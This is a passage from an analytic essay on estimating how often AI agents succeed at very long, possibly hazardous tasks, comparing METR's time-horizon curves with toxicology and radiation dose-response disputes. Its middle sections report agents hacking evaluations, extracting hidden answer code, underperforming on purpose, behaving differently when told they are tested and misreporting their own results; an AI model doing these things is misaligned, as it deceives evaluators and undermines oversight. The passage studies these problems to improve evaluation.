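METR's practice of counting only successful human attempts has the opposite effect and lowers the estimated horizons. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so errors that barely affect the trend can still substantially change a limit stated in hours.

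Removing all the noise from the task lengths isn't always right, either. Suppose a developer has only an expert's guess that a hazardous task would take 400 hours. The guess may be too high, and the task easier than it looks. A curve fitted to guessed lengths allows for that possibility, provided those guesses are as accurate as this one. A curve corrected to true lengths does not, so the developer has to add the uncertainty about the 400 hours separately.

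### Averaging over curves

*Model averaging* accounts for uncertainty about which curve to use. The analyst fits several curve families, weights each one, and averages their predicted success rates. To get an interval, the analyst either repeats these steps on bootstrapped data or draws from each curve's range of error in proportion to its weight.

The weights usually depend on how well each curve fits. One common rule makes each weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2), so a curve whose AIC is two points higher than the best curve's gets 37% of the best curve's weight. For the benzophenone data, this rule gives the probit curve a weight of 39%, the logistic 38% and the toxicological Weibull 23%.

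Averaging the logistic, probit and survival Weibull curves with equal weights gives the two-hour agent a 3.0% chance of success on a 60-hour task and a 1% horizon of about 180 hours. On much longer tasks, the probit and Weibull predictions are close to zero, so the average is about a third of the logistic prediction. Averaging is therefore safer than choosing the best-fitting curve, which might predict almost no rare successes.

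AIC weights come mostly from results near the middle of the curve or on easy tasks, and those results cannot show which tail is right. Suppose the analyst averages only the logistic and the survival Weibull. A six-point difference in AIC gives the better-fitting curve 95% of the weight. The averaged success rate on the 60-hour task is then 4.9% if the logistic fits better and 0.3% if the Weibull does. Two or three unexpected failures on one-minute tasks could produce that six-point difference. The weights would then look like strong evidence about rare success even if no agent had attempted a long task.

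Real data are often not enough to tell which curve fits best. Nguyen and Fithian compared a shared-slope logistic curve with two more flexible versions. The three curves nearly coincided for the strongest AIs and differed mainly in the tail for the weakest. Most comparisons for a single AI were inconclusive, and a clear difference appeared only when they pooled all 26 AIs.

Moss found the same difficulty with the growth of horizons over time. Four trend shapes fitted METR's data about equally well. A straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale predicted that AIs would reach a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while a quadratic trend predicted July 2028 to March 2032. Each range is a 95% interval that assumes its trend shape is correct. Moss concluded that the choice between shapes depended on prior beliefs.

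Analysts who average success curves can likewise set the weights by judgement and say so, or show the tail under each curve separately. Either is more informative than an average whose weights depend on how agents perform on one-minute tasks.

### The upper bound on success

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent should use the lower bound on its success rate. Someone judging whether the agent is dangerous should, to be cautious, use the upper bound on its success rate at the length of the hazardous task, or equivalently the upper bound on its 1% horizon. This matches toxicologists' use of the lower bound on a benchmark dose, because a long task corresponds to a low dose.

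The two-hour agent has an estimated success rate of 1% on a 415-hour task. A 10% slope error alone gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 2.4%. Adding a factor-of-two error in h, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, raises the upper bound to 3.6%. If a regulator's limit were 2%, the point estimate would be below it, but both upper bounds would exceed it.

Steepening the slope to allow for noisy task times can seem careful because it avoids exaggerating what agents can do, but it also lowers the estimated chance of a rare dangerous success. METR cannot rule out that the true correction is close to zero, so an analyst who wants an upper bound should not apply the correction in full.

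The resulting bound may be too high to be useful. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncorrected logistic curve puts even the central estimate of the 1% horizon at 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested the AI on tasks nearly that long, so getting a much lower bound without further assumptions requires running it on longer tasks and counting its successes.

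## Failures on easy tasks and false passes on hard ones

Counting successes on longer tasks helps only if the scores are right. When real successes are rare, a few wrongly scored runs can outnumber them. Failures on easy tasks matter too, because a fitted curve uses results on one-minute tasks to predict success on tasks that take months.

### How lapses flatten the curve

A *lapse* is a failure at a task well within the agent's ability. An agent that can repair a large program may still occasionally misread a one-line question. The logistic curve doesn't account for lapses. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so each failure there makes the curve fit much worse.

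METR gives the example of an agent that succeeds only 90% of the time on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. In 100 runs, the ten failures lower the log-likelihood by 6.9 each, or 69 points in all. A curve that predicted 90% would score about 37 points higher, so fitting moves the curve toward 90% on these tasks even if it then fits other tasks poorly. This mainly makes the slope shallower. For the strongest agents, the suite has too few very long tasks to prevent this.

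METR tested the size of the effect by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR did not report 1% horizons, but its figures imply them:

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied 1% horizon | Implied success rate on a 400-hour task |
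|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 27,000 hours | 11% |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 hours | 14,000 hours | 9% |
| Standard logistic, all tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | about 1,000 hours | 2 to 3% |

Most of this agent's apparent chance of success on very long tasks therefore comes from its failures on the shortest ones. The last row probably overcorrects, since some 10-minute tasks may really be hard for the AI. Of the AIs METR examined, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a much lower 50% horizon after the change, probably because its horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

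The ceiling in the second row is METR's simplest remedy. It multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so the agent always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing. METR took the 0.5% figure from research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, and says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

METR also tried choosing the curve with the smallest squared errors, which limits how much a single surprising failure can shift the curve. But this method also gives little weight to a surprising success on a very long task. A ceiling is better for studying rare success because it changes the curve mainly at the easy end.

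### One blink in 300 trials

Psychologists who study perception have the same problem. They show an observer a signal many times at several strengths and fit a curve to the share of correct answers. Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes no mistakes at the strongest signal until the last trial, when the observer blinks, misses the signal, and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

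Their remedy is a curve with adjustable limits at both ends:

observed success rate = g + (1 − g − λ) × p

Here p is the underlying curve, λ is the lapse rate, and g is the chance of a correct answer when the observer sees nothing. When Wichmann and Hill estimated λ from the data, the fitted slope was 1.062 after the blink, almost the same as before it.

In their simulations, curves that ignored lapses had slopes up to 30% too shallow. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, an error of that size would raise the estimated 1% horizon from 415 hours to about 4,100 hours. Collecting more trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval. The bias was largest in designs that included signals the observer detected more than 90% of the time. Testing a strong agent on METR's suite is similar, because most of the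 tasks are easy for it.

Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the lapse rate, λ, vary between 0 and 6%. Fixing λ worked only if the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of the chosen value, so METR's 0.5% allowance may be too small for some agents. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, questions whether letting λ vary removes the bias for every choice of signal strengths. Evaluators can estimate λ more reliably by including plenty of trivial tasks, where almost any failure must be a lapse.

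### When most passes are false

A *false pass* is a run that counts as a success although the agent did not do the task as intended. The agent may have found the answer file, or the scoring program may accept wrong answers. Suppose the agent genuinely succeeds with probability p, and a run that would otherwise fail becomes a false pass with probability g. The observed success rate is then

g + (1 − g) × p

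With a true success rate of 1% and a false-pass rate of 2%, about 3% of runs pass, and two thirds of those passes are false. The same false-pass rate hardly matters near the 50% horizon:

| True success rate | Observed, with 2% false passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

The observed curve never falls below 2%, so it has no 1% horizon. An analyst who didn't know this might draw a logistic curve through the two-hour agent's 50% horizon and the 3% observed at 415 hours, and conclude that the 1% horizon is about 2,300 hours.

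Toxicologists deal with the same problem whenever some animals die or develop tumours without receiving any of the chemical. They keep an undosed control group, measure its response rate, and remove that background with *Abbott's correction*, named after the entomologist who published it in 1925:

true rate = (observed rate − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 10% of undosed insects die and 28% of dosed insects die. Out of every 100 dosed insects, 10 would have died anyway, so the poison killed 18 of the other 90, or 20%. *Fitting the psychometric function* describes the psychologists' curve, which has adjustable upper and lower limits, as an extended version of the formula used in this calculation.

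The correction is much less useful when false passes outnumber real successes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 independent runs pass. If the evaluator knows that the false-pass rate g is exactly 2%, the corrected success rate is 1.0%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 2.3%. If g could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the central estimate could be anywhere from zero to 2%, even before accounting for sampling error.

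An evaluator also needs an equivalent of the undosed group. A long task corresponds to a low dose, so the natural control is a task that nobody could complete honestly, where every pass must be false. But Abbott's correction assumes that the background rate is the same at every dose. Agents' false-pass rate may well rise as tasks get harder, because an agent that can do a task properly has less reason to look for a shortcut.

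### How often agents cheat

False passes are common on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable AIs at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than 8 hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

If 40% of all runs on those tasks appeared to succeed, for example, the 16% would imply a false-pass rate of nearly 10% before anyone checked for cheating. At the same rate, a much longer task with a true success rate of 1% would have an observed rate of 10.5%, and nine in ten of its passes would be false.

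METR's standard rule is to count every detected cheating attempt as a failure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public AI METR had tested with its usual setup, this choice decided the answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
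| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures assumes the agent could not have done the task honestly, which will sometimes be wrong. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would avoid both problems.

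Scoring can also be wrong. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it generally changed or removed tasks because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First* (2026), an AI-written news report, reports that the startup Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time. If that means 8.5% of wrong answers passed, an agent that truly succeeds 1% of the time would score over 9%.

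Cheating rates differ too much between AIs for one correction to fit them all. The AI safety firm Gray Swan tested leading AIs on 25 scenarios designed to reveal cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the scenarios deliberately tempt agents to cheat, these rates are not estimates of g for an ordinary suite.

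The rate can also depend on whether the AI knows that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which one line added to the prompt told the AI that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who measures g on obviously artificial control tasks may therefore get a figure that is far too low for the real suite.

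Only undetected cheating inflates METR's scores, but even a small amount matters when the true success rate is low. If an AI cheats successfully in 10% of runs and reviewers miss one case in ten, the false-pass rate is 1%, as high as the true success rate in the example. METR also warns that if future AIs visibly misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

### Ability that a test misses

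Tests can also make an agent look less capable than it is. The evaluator may give it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too small a budget. In AISI's simulated attacks, for example, performance was still improving at the token limit. In June 2025, Peters (2025) estimated that the best AIs had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes on offensive cybersecurity tasks, but listed single-shot testing as a clear limitation of the study.

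If poor tools halve an agent's horizon at every success rate, its estimated 1% horizon is half what it should be. A budget limit can reduce the horizon much more at low success rates. An agent that needs 200 million tokens for a very long task will fail with a limit of 100 million, however many times the evaluator runs it. An attacker who can pay for the larger budget does not have that limit.

An AI may also refuse a hazardous task or fail it deliberately. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably refuses less often, and access to its raw reasoning. Deliberate failure is harder to rule out. If an AI deliberately fails every run of a dangerous task, its measured success rate is zero, and more runs make that wrong estimate look more certain.

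Reading an AI's reasoning provides some evidence of whether it is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the AI was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review detected many cases of cheating. GPT-5.6 was less reassuring when the evaluator Apollo tested it for deliberate underperformance. Forkast reports that the AI tried to work out the purpose of one of the tests and adjust its behaviour, but was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of the samples where it tried this. An AI that guessed correctly more often could hide its ability more effectively.

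### Reading the passes

An evaluator with 30 passes in 1,000 runs can learn more from reading the 30 passing transcripts than from fitting another curve. If a careful reader finds that ten of the passes are genuine, the estimated success rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Abbott's correction gave a wider interval, from almost zero to 2.3%, even with the false-pass rate known exactly. Refitting the curve cannot separate the ten genuine passes from the other twenty, because a logistic curve with false passes can look very much like one with a shallower slope and no false passes.

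A transcript also helps the evaluator judge whether a false pass is harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one METR task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. That pass is some evidence that the model can get information it was not meant to see, though not that it could have done the assigned work. If the task is to break into a computer, breaking in by an unintended route may do just as much damage as breaking in by the intended one.

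The reader has to check the work itself, because the agent's description of it may be false. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the AI had misreported the numbers in its own code. For a task that takes a person hundreds of hours, checking may require an expert and a lot of time, but at a 3% pass rate only a few runs need it.

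Failed runs are harder to check because there are so many of them. If an evaluator reads 100 randomly chosen failures and finds no sign that the agent could have succeeded, it could still have been capable of success in up to about 3% of all the failures, which is three times the success rate in the example. Rerunning the task with better tools and a larger budget is therefore usually a better way to look for hidden ability than reading more failures.

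## The dispute over risk at low doses

An evaluator can close every loophole, rerun the longest tasks with better tools and still see no successes. The true success rate may then be zero, or too low to show up in that many runs. Toxicologists have argued since the 1960s about what to assume when they face the same problem at low doses, and radiation regulators were still arguing about it in 2026. Fitting curves has not settled the question, and the stronger arguments on each side have been about how a very small dose could cause harm at all.

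### A virtually safe dose

Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, started from the fact that no experiment can prove absolute safety. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. They proposed treating a risk of one in 100 million as "virtual safety". Showing directly that a dose is that safe would take about 460 million tumour-free mice, so they worked it out indirectly:

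1. Find the highest risk compatible with the results at the tested dose. For 100 tumour-free mice, this is 4.5%.
2. Express that risk and the target risk in standard deviations on a bell curve. A 4.5% risk is 1.695 standard deviations below the mean, and one in 100 million is 5.612 below it.
3. Divide the dose by ten for every standard deviation between them. The gap is 3.917, so the virtually safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

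The last step uses their deliberately shallow slope of one standard deviation for each tenfold change in dose. On the same scale, ordinary poisons have slopes of about 10 to 50 or more, and antibiotics about 3. The method is cautious as long as the true curve's average slope between the tested dose and the safe dose is at least one, even if the curve isn't a probit.

They advised against extrapolating with the slope fitted to the data, even with a confidence interval around it. A very large experiment would narrow that interval, but the slope could still differ at doses nobody had tested.

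The next table compares their rule with *low-dose linearity*, the assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way to zero:

| Tumour-free mice | Highest risk compatible with the result | Dose reduction under Mantel and Bryan's rule | Dose reduction under low-dose linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 190,000 times | 37 million times |
| 100 | 4.5% | 8,300 times | 4.5 million times |
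| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1,000 times | 460,000 times |

So a slope that looked very cautious beside those of known poisons allows doses 200 to 500 times higher than a straight line does.

Weil (1972) objected to the whole approach because the slopes of dose-response curves vary with the strain, sex, age and diet of the animals, and can vary enormously within one experiment. Weil preferred a large fixed safety factor, such as 1/5,000 of the lowest dose that causes cancer. But calling such a factor safe still assumes something about the curve. If the lowest effective dose gives 5% of animals cancer, a dose 5,000 times smaller carries a risk of one in 100,000 under low-dose linearity and about one in 20 million under Mantel and Bryan's slope.

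For AI agents, a slope of one isn't cautious. Under the logistic curve from the earlier examples, the two-hour agent's success rate falls from 5.1% on 60-hour tasks to 1% on 415-hour tasks, a slope of only 0.82 on Mantel and Bryan's scale. Starting from the 60-hour result, their rule would put the 1% horizon at about 295 hours instead of 415. An evaluator who wanted a cautious slope would have to choose a lower one, without a large collection of well-measured tails to base it on.

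### Twenty-four thousand mice

Mantel and Schneiderman (1975), in *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking*, argued that even "mega-mouse" experiments, with very large numbers of animals, would be futile at very low doses. The US National Center for Toxicological Research ran a very large experiment with a more modest aim. In this ED01 study, it fed mice the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1% (the "effective dose 01" of the name). Ordinary studies at the time could not detect increases smaller than about 4 to 6%.

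According to a review for the UK's Food Standards Agency, the study used 24,192 female mice in 81 treatment groups, with seven doses from 30 to 150 parts per million in food, plus undosed controls. Liver tumours rose almost in a straight line with dose. Bladder tumours were rare at the lower doses and rose sharply at the higher ones. The same chemical in the same mice had produced one curve that suggested low-dose linearity and another that suggested a *no-effect dose*, below which there is no response.

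The original investigators rejected the idea of a no-effect dose. Several other groups then reanalysed the data:

- A task force of the Society of Toxicology took into account when each tumour appeared and found a clear no-effect dose for bladder tumours. The original investigators replied that the task force's curve predicted too many bladder tumours in undosed mice.
- Gaylor had a single pathologist re-examine the bladder tumours. There was no trend between 0 and 60 parts per million, and Gaylor concluded that the shape of the curve in that range was uncertain.
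- Purchase and Auton plotted the bladder results against the logarithm of dose, which made a no-effect dose look more convincing. When they put the tumour rate on a logarithmic scale too, it disappeared.
- Waddell drew a straight line through tumour rates on a logarithmic dose scale and found no-effect doses for both organs.

Waddell's result depends heavily on the choice of scale. A rising straight line on a logarithmic dose scale always reaches zero at some positive dose, so this method will yield an apparent no-effect dose whether or not a real one exists.

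The experiment was large, but it was not designed to find a no-effect dose, and its lowest dose was a fifth of its highest. A group at a much lower dose would have helped little, for the same reason as in Bliss's beetle experiment.

Poirier and colleagues arguably explained more with a much smaller study of the mechanism. They gave groups of four or five mice the same chemical and measured how much of it attached to their DNA. The amount rose in proportion to dose in both the liver and the bladder, so a failure of low doses to reach the DNA can't explain the flat part of the bladder curve. Something that happens after the chemical attaches must differ between the organs. Poirier and colleagues concluded that this kind of DNA damage is necessary but not sufficient for tumours.

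Two later experiments had similar disputes. Peto and colleagues tested 16 doses of nitrosamines on 4,080 rats and reported a linear response at low doses. Waddell reanalysed the results on a logarithmic dose scale and reported a sharp no-effect dose for tumours of the oesophagus. Bailey and colleagues used 40,800 trout, more animals than ED01. Three of the nine curves they tried fitted the results. As the dose fell, the response fell faster than a straight line would predict, and linear extrapolation put the virtually safe dose 500 to 1,500 times lower than the other curves did.

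### Adding to a process already under way

Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) offered an argument for low-dose linearity that doesn't depend on the choice of curve. People get cancer even without the chemical under study, because of other carcinogens and spontaneous errors in cells. Suppose the chemical adds to the same process. Call the existing background d0, measured as an equivalent dose, and let F(D) be the cancer risk at a total dose D. The extra risk from a new dose d is then

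F(d0 + d) − F(d0) ≈ F′(d0) × d

F′(d0) is the slope of the curve at the background dose. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a small new dose adds risk in proportion to its size. This holds even if the curve bends sharply near zero, because everyone already receives a background dose.

To see how much this matters, take a curve that is far from linear, F(D) = 1% × D², and a background of one unit. The chemical either works through a separate process, starting from zero, or adds to the background:

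| New dose | Extra risk if the chemical acts separately | Extra risk if it adds to the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 unit | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| 0.01 unit | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

In the second column, each tenfold cut in dose reduces the risk a hundredfold. In the third, the cut from 0.1 to 0.01 unit reduces it only about tenfold. At the lowest dose, the two estimates of risk differ by a factor of 200.

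Abbott's correction for background deaths assumes that the background is separate. Crump and colleagues pointed out that Mantel and Bryan's use of it was therefore not neutral. (False passes in AI tests really are mostly separate from genuine successes, so their presence is no reason to expect a linear tail.)

"Small" doesn't have to mean very small. For the multistage curves that Crump and colleagues studied, if the experimental dose doubles the background cancer rate, a straight line from that point down to the background overstates the extra risk at tiny doses by at most 44%. If the dose adds a hundred times the background rate, the line can overstate that extra risk by a factor of about 22.

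The argument's obvious weak point is that the chemical may not cause cancer through the same process as background cases. Vinyl chloride causes angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that there is almost no background to add to. Crump and colleagues answered that most cancers caused by chemicals look the same as spontaneous ones, and that about one in five Americans developed cancer, so most carcinogens would have a substantial background to add to. They thought experiments could test whether particular carcinogens act together. Their argument is mainly about agents that permanently alter single cells, and may not apply to agents that change whole tissues or, for example, gut bacteria.

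A defender of no-effect doses can also accept the shared process but argue that the background is too low to matter. F′(d0) would then be zero, and a small addition would do nothing. Opponents reply that cancer starts in a single cell and that cells differ. If each cell has its own no-effect dose and some of those doses are close to the background, a small addition pushes a few more cells past theirs. The response of the whole body can then be linear even though no single cell's response is. The same reasoning applies to people with different no-effect doses.

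Another complaint was that linear extrapolation set limits too low for most additives to be useful. Suppose a company feeds animals a diet containing 10% of a new additive, sees no tumours and can rule out a risk above 1%. To guarantee a risk below one in 100 million, linear extrapolation allows only 100 parts per billion in food. Mantel wanted a rule that rewarded companies for careful tests by permitting higher doses. Crump and colleagues admitted that their conclusion encouraged companies to test badly, but did not think this justified adopting a curve they believed was wrong.

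Additivity does not determine the size of the risk. In the example above, a background ten times lower would make the slope ten times shallower. "Linear" means that halving a small dose halves the extra risk, but that extra risk could be negligible.

### Three positions on radiation

The longest-running version of this dispute concerns radiation. Radiation protection usually relies on the *linear no-threshold* model, in which any dose, however small, adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. Most critics of the model believe either that doses below some threshold have no effect or that low doses are beneficial, an idea called *hormesis*.

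The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed all three positions in a proposed rule of July 2026. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. (For gamma rays, this is about 100 millisieverts, the unit in which regulators set limits.) Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from the background rate of cancer. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to BEIR VII, the National Academies' 2006 report on low-dose radiation, which also supported the linear model. If a low dose raised that to 20.1%, researchers would need about 2.5 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could produce the same result.

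Studies of nuclear workers have reduced the gap. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) followed 167,003 British radiation workers for an average of 32 years. The death rate from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert, with a 90% interval from 6% to 53%. For a worker who received 100 millisieverts over a career, the increase is about 3%. In the 2023 results from INWORKS, which covers about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray. The estimate was about twice as high, though less precise, when the researchers used only doses below 100 milligrays. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* says that results so far from INWORKS and the US Million Person Study support a linear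 relationship for some cancers, even at low doses.

This is good evidence against a no-effect dose anywhere near 100 millisieverts. It is much weaker evidence about the risk at one millisievert, because a curve that was flat up to a few millisieverts and then rose in a straight line would fit the workers' results almost as well.

The case for a no-effect dose is that cells repair damaged DNA, and the body removes many cells whose DNA isn't repaired. If these defences deal with all the damage from a small dose, that dose is harmless. Some radiation injuries do have a no-effect dose. Skin damage, for instance, occurs only when many cells die, and regulators can set the limit for skin safely below the dose at which it begins.

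The NRC rejected this argument for cancer because of how radiation causes the disease. A no-effect dose would require DNA repair to be totally effective at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be harmless. The body's later defences are efficient but can fail, and the NRC sees no reason to think they treat tumours caused by radiation differently from spontaneous ones. This reasoning is very close to Crump and colleagues' premise that if the defences already let some spontaneous cancers through, a little more of the same damage should lead to a few more. The NRC also cites a 2020 review that concluded any no-effect dose would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a worker may legally receive in a year.

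The NRC accepts that repair and adaptive responses complicate the linear model, and that the margin of error at very low doses includes zero risk. Radiation scientists therefore often assume a shallower slope at low doses, but they disagree about how much shallower the slope should be.

Hormesis needs a stronger mechanism than a no-effect dose does, because the defences that a small dose stimulates would have to prevent more background cancers than the dose causes. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model, largely on the basis of hormesis. The petitioners proposed doubling the dose limit for workers and raising the public's limit to match. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, saying there was no compelling evidence for using hormesis as a basis for regulation and that no authoritative scientific body supported doing so.

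The human evidence shows why a simple correlation isn't enough to settle this dispute. The review *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies in which places with more natural radiation had less cancer, but such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. People near the radon-rich Misasa spa in Japan also had low cancer mortality, but a later study that compared Misasa residents by the radon levels in their homes found no difference.

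### The order and the rule

In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury. A determinate limit is a fixed level below which no further precautions are needed, which makes most sense if there is a no-effect dose. The American Institute of Physics reports that the order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

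At an NRC meeting in July 2025, some speakers called the model inappropriate for low doses and others said recent science still supported it. According to AIP, Craig Little of the Health Physics Society pointed out that current standards are based on data from people who received very high doses.

A year later the NRC kept the linear model because it had found no suitable replacement, and concluded that the evidence didn't support determinate limits for cancer. It proposed dropping ALARA, the rule that facilities must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limit. The NRC said ALARA had no clear stopping point, so facilities spent too much on removing tiny doses. It would replace ALARA with a set of fixed dose levels, each triggering specified precautions. The NRC estimated that the whole proposed rule would save the industry about $9.5 million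 a year. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January 2026.

Critics of the proposal mostly accept the same curve. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* notes that the NRC itself confirmed the science behind the linear model. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, an Associated Press report, McDermott (2026) quotes Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. She worried that the rule leaves the annual limit for workers at 50 millisieverts, when the international recommendation is an average of 20. Workers' average doses have stayed well below the limit with ALARA in place. But Higley also said that minimising dose can backfire, because a worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm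 than the radiation.

A linear curve can't settle this disagreement, because it implies that halving a tiny dose halves a tiny risk but doesn't determine how much anyone should pay for that reduction.

The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the final radiation rule was scheduled for 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

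### What carries over to AI

None of these scientists was writing about AI agents, so the comparisons below are inferences from their arguments, and evaluators have not tested them.

The closest equivalent to a no-effect dose is a skill that a task requires and the agent completely lacks. For example, an agent that can only write text will fail every run of a task that requires handling laboratory equipment. But the success curve averages over many tasks, and some long tasks will not need the missing skill, just as cells have different no-effect doses.

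How much protection this gives depends on how often the skill is needed. Suppose that every ten hours of work has a 20% chance of requiring it. About 11% of 100-hour tasks can then be done without it, but only about one in 7,500 of 400-hour tasks. The average success rate never reaches zero, but it falls so quickly that the difference may not matter. The protection can also disappear suddenly if a person does the laboratory work, a developer adds a tool, or the next version of the agent has the skill.

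If each step has an independent chance of error, the result is the exponential curve instead. That curve never reaches exactly zero, so every dose has some effect, but it isn't linear at low doses either. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, going from 100 steps to 200 cuts its success rate by a factor of about 170, whereas a straight line would halve it.

The biological argument that many small chances add up to a linear risk relies on the fact that cancer can start from one altered cell among a huge number. A long task corresponds to a low dose in the algebra, but the argument doesn't carry over to task length because every step of a long task has to go right.

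It does carry over to the number of attempts against separate targets. As long as even one success is unlikely, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of attempts, and it is zero only if the chance per attempt is zero. A developer who blocks half of all attempts halves the risk, and must then decide, as the NRC does, how much further reduction is worth paying for.

Additivity to background matters most when the AI helps people who would sometimes succeed without it. Let d0 be what a group of attackers can do on their own and d what the AI adds. If both contribute to the same work, the extra chance of success is roughly F′(d0) × d, so even modest help adds some risk.

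As an illustration, attackers might have a 1% chance of success on their own and a success curve with the same slope as the two-hour agent's, 0.86. If the AI lets them handle tasks that are 10% longer at every success rate, their chance rises to 1.085%. If it lets them handle tasks that are 20% longer, their chance rises to 1.17%, so doubling the help doubles the added risk. An evaluator who tested the AI alone on the whole attack might see only failures and miss this increase.

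The objections also apply to AI. If every group fails at a step the AI can't help with, such as obtaining a restricted material, then F′(d0) is zero and the AI's help makes no difference. The usual reply, that groups differ, applies here because some groups may already have the material and lack only what the AI provides. If nobody has ever come close to succeeding without AI, there is no background to add to, as with the rare cancer that vinyl chloride causes, and the argument is uninformative.

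Crump and colleagues also assumed that a higher dose never lowers the response, which may not hold for AI help. A novice who trusted biological advice with errors like those in Mythos 5.1's advice might do worse than one using a textbook. As in hormesis, the slope would then be negative at low doses. This effect needs direct evidence, and it could disappear as the advice improves.

A trial could compare people with and without the AI, but it would need more than 200,000 attempts in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.085%. If a trial of realistic size found no difference, that would not rule out such a rise, just as 100 tumour-free mice do not rule out a small cancer risk.

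Failed runs can provide some evidence about mechanism. If 100 runs at a long task all stop at the same step, the agent may lack a skill, which evaluators can test by completing that step for it and seeing whether it can finish. If the runs stop at many different steps, and the agent has managed every step in at least one run, then no single skill is missing and a complete success is possible, even though all 100 runs failed. Both agents would score zero out of 100, and fitting a curve to the scores alone would not distinguish them.

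## Stopping the curve near the data

Regulators have to set limits while toxicologists still disagree about the effects of low doses. They usually trust a fitted curve only near the doses that an experiment covered, and switch to a simple rule chosen in advance for lower doses. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses carcinogens this way. Evaluators could treat rare successes by AI agents similarly, though one part of the method works badly for this purpose.

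### The benchmark dose

A *benchmark dose* is the dose that produces a fixed, modest added response, such as 10%. According to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), Crump introduced the term in 1984, eight years after arguing for low-dose linearity. If P(d) is the share of animals responding at dose d, the added response is

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Extra risk again uses Abbott's correction for background responses. If 2% of undosed animals develop a tumour, an extra risk of 10% means that 11.8% of dosed animals develop one.

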